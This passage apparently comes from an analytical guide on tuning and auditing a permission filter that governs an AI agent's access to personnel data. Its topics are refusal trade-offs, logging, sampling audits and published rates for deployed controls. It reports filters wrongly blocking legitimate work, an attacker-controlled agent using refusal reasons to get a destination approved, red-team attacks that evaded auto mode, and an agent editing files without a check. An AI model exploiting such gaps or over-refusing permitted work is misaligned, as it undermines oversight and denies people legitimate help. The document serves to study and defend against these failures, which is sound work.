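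A department that buys a filter can work out how its maker weighed successful attacks against wrongly blocked requests. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested a filter that blocks requests whose risk score is above a limit. Lowering the limit from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks and blocked 77 more legitimate requests. Anyone who keeps the limit at 75 on such traffic is therefore treating a successful attack as less than 0.84 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked request.

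That ratio applies only to traffic like the test's, with about two attacks for every legitimate request. If only 1 request in 100 were an attack, the same change would block about 163 legitimate requests for each extra attack it stopped. The test also used invented requests. Ali and colleagues advise organisations to calibrate the limit on their own logged decisions, separately for each class of tool.

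### Better tiers instead of more questions

The personal tier adds so much to the day's total because it mixes different kinds of request, such as one from a payroll company that needs a home address and one from a manager who is curious about it. Suppose the filter could use the recipient to separate the personal items into two halves, one with a 1% risk per item and the other with 29%. Sharing the first half and withholding the second would bring the day's total to about 860 without anyone having to answer a question, close to the 810 that excellent reviewers would achieve.

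*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) found a similar problem with broad categories. The study tested models that decide which of 15 permissions an agent needs for an office task, and most of the settings required more confidence for riskier permissions. Noyan had decided in advance that the system would be fit for use if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and the share of grants that were correct, averaged across the permissions, was at least 90%.

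None of the six settings met both conditions. The recommended setting reached 91.5% on the second condition but left 21% of tasks without something they needed. A quarter of the wrongly granted permissions were for reading databases, which counted as a single permission whatever the database contained. Noyan concludes that finer categories would now help more than a better model.

### Logging refusals

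The department needs a record of each decision before it can check any of its estimates. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a log that stores the decision, the reason and the time for every tool call. An organisation can use this log to calculate the filter's coverage, how often it refuses and how often it asks. Microsoft recommends also recording which agent acted, on whose behalf, in what role and on which resource. The log should name the type of item but leave out its contents, so that it doesn't store copies of private documents such as sick notes.

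A count of refusals does not show whether they were right. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about Claude Code customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal. It presents this as evidence that the filter is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks. But a filter that blocked harmless actions at random could produce the same percentage.

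A new filter can start by logging its decisions without enforcing them, but this is safe only if another control is already in place. In the personnel case, a log-only filter with no other control would share everything, a loss of 55,560 minutes a day. The department should test the filter on past requests instead.

### Auditing what was shared and what was withheld

When the filter withholds an item, nobody finds out whether sharing it would have been fine. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. The same problem affects tests of existing products. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the test could not include overreaching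 actions that nobody noticed.

Lawyers have learned that checking only one group is misleading. When software helps them search for relevant documents, they often estimate what they missed by sampling only the documents that nobody read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an invented example with five million documents. Based on a sample of the unread documents, the review found an estimated 76% of the relevant ones. The estimate falls to 37% when all groups are sampled, mainly because reviewers had read about 300,000 relevant documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant. Judges in two large US cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, rejected plans to sample only the unread documents.

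A filter's owner should sample items that the filter shared, items it withheld and items that people decided on. ACEDS warns that reviewers may be biased if they know that every document in a sample was originally rejected. The auditor should therefore see all the items mixed together, without the original decisions.

The personnel department could audit five routine items, five personal ones and one highly sensitive one each working day. At five minutes an item, this takes 55 minutes a day. After 20 working days, the department will have checked 100 of 16,000 routine items, so each inappropriate one it finds represents about 160 inappropriate items among the 16,000.

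The sample size needed depends on what would change the setting. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* notes that random sampling becomes burdensome when the documents sought are very rare. If the department finds one inappropriate item among 100 routine items, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, still well below the 9.1% at which it should stop sharing routine items. If it finds 15 among 100 personal items, the true rate is probably between 9% and 23%. That is enough to rule out sharing them all, but the catch rate needed to justify asking could still be from about 81% to 94%.

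An audit of the filter's decisions also misses actions the filter never checks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic reported, largely because the agent could edit files without a check. The department should therefore also sample the messages and forms that left the system.

### Contesting a refusal

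People need a quick way to object when the filter withholds something they need. The refusal should give a reason they can act on. They can then ask a named colleague to release the item. In an example from *Before the Tool Call*, a banking agent tells the user that a recipient is not on the approved list, without revealing the bank's internal rules.

Suppose an objection takes one minute of the user's time and one of a colleague's. If users object to every wrong refusal in the personal tier, *W* falls from 5 minutes to 2 and the department saves 459 minutes a day. But users will sometimes object to correct refusals, and three extra leaks a day would cancel the saving. The colleague should therefore check the purpose and the recipient, and refuse if either is unclear.

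The agent should not be able to file objections itself. Ali and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's control could use the stated reason for a refusal to get a new destination approved. Objections are also a poor substitute for an audit, because users object only to the refusals they notice, and objections don't reveal leaks.

### Revising the settings

After a month, the department can replace its guesses with results. Suppose the audit finds that only 8% of personal items are inappropriate, and comparing tasks with and without the items gives a *W* of 12 minutes. Withholding the personal tier then loses about 1,990 minutes a day. Asking reviewers as good as Yan's participants, who also refused 6% of appropriate requests, loses about 1,310. The department should now ask, although under its original estimates asking was not worthwhile.

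A system can make some of these adjustments automatically. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert checks every decision below a confidence threshold and a random share of the others. If that share is 5%, each error found in it counts as 20, since about 19 similar ones went unchecked. An error found in the random share raises the threshold, so the expert checks more decisions. An error among the decisions that the expert always checks lowers the threshold slightly.

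Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review settles at a level chosen in advance, as long as errors remain common. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, which suits a filter that can share, ask or withhold. Its method also randomly checks some accepted and some rejected cases. Both methods treat the expert reviewer's answer as correct, so a department whose reviewers miss a third of bad requests cannot rely on these guarantees.

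Changes also need testing on cases that nobody used to design them. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The department should repeat its audit whenever the assistant gets a new task or a new model, because either can change the risk in every tier.

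### How deployed controls compare

If the personnel department shared only routine items, it would wrongly withhold 163 of 955 appropriate items a day, or 17%. Published rates are far lower. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system governing more than 20 agents on Microsoft's cloud network blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations over eight months, though it doesn't explain how this was measured.

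These systems had an easier task than the personnel filter. Most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, and Microsoft's agents could read data about core systems but not change them. Malik and colleagues count no unauthorised changes in the eight months, but that count does not show whether agents read or passed on data they should not have.

At Microsoft, the median time to change an access rule also fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 when the teams that run each tool took over its rules from a central group. If a bad rule in the personnel department withholds 20 appropriate personal items a day, fixing it 4.5 days sooner saves 450 minutes.

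Users of auto mode have settled on tiers much like the department's. Anthropic designed the filter never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the health technology company Garner Health set the filter not to approve emails or chat messages to other people, and that an engineer at Gusto checks every step by hand when working on live systems. They still let auto mode decide on most of their other work.
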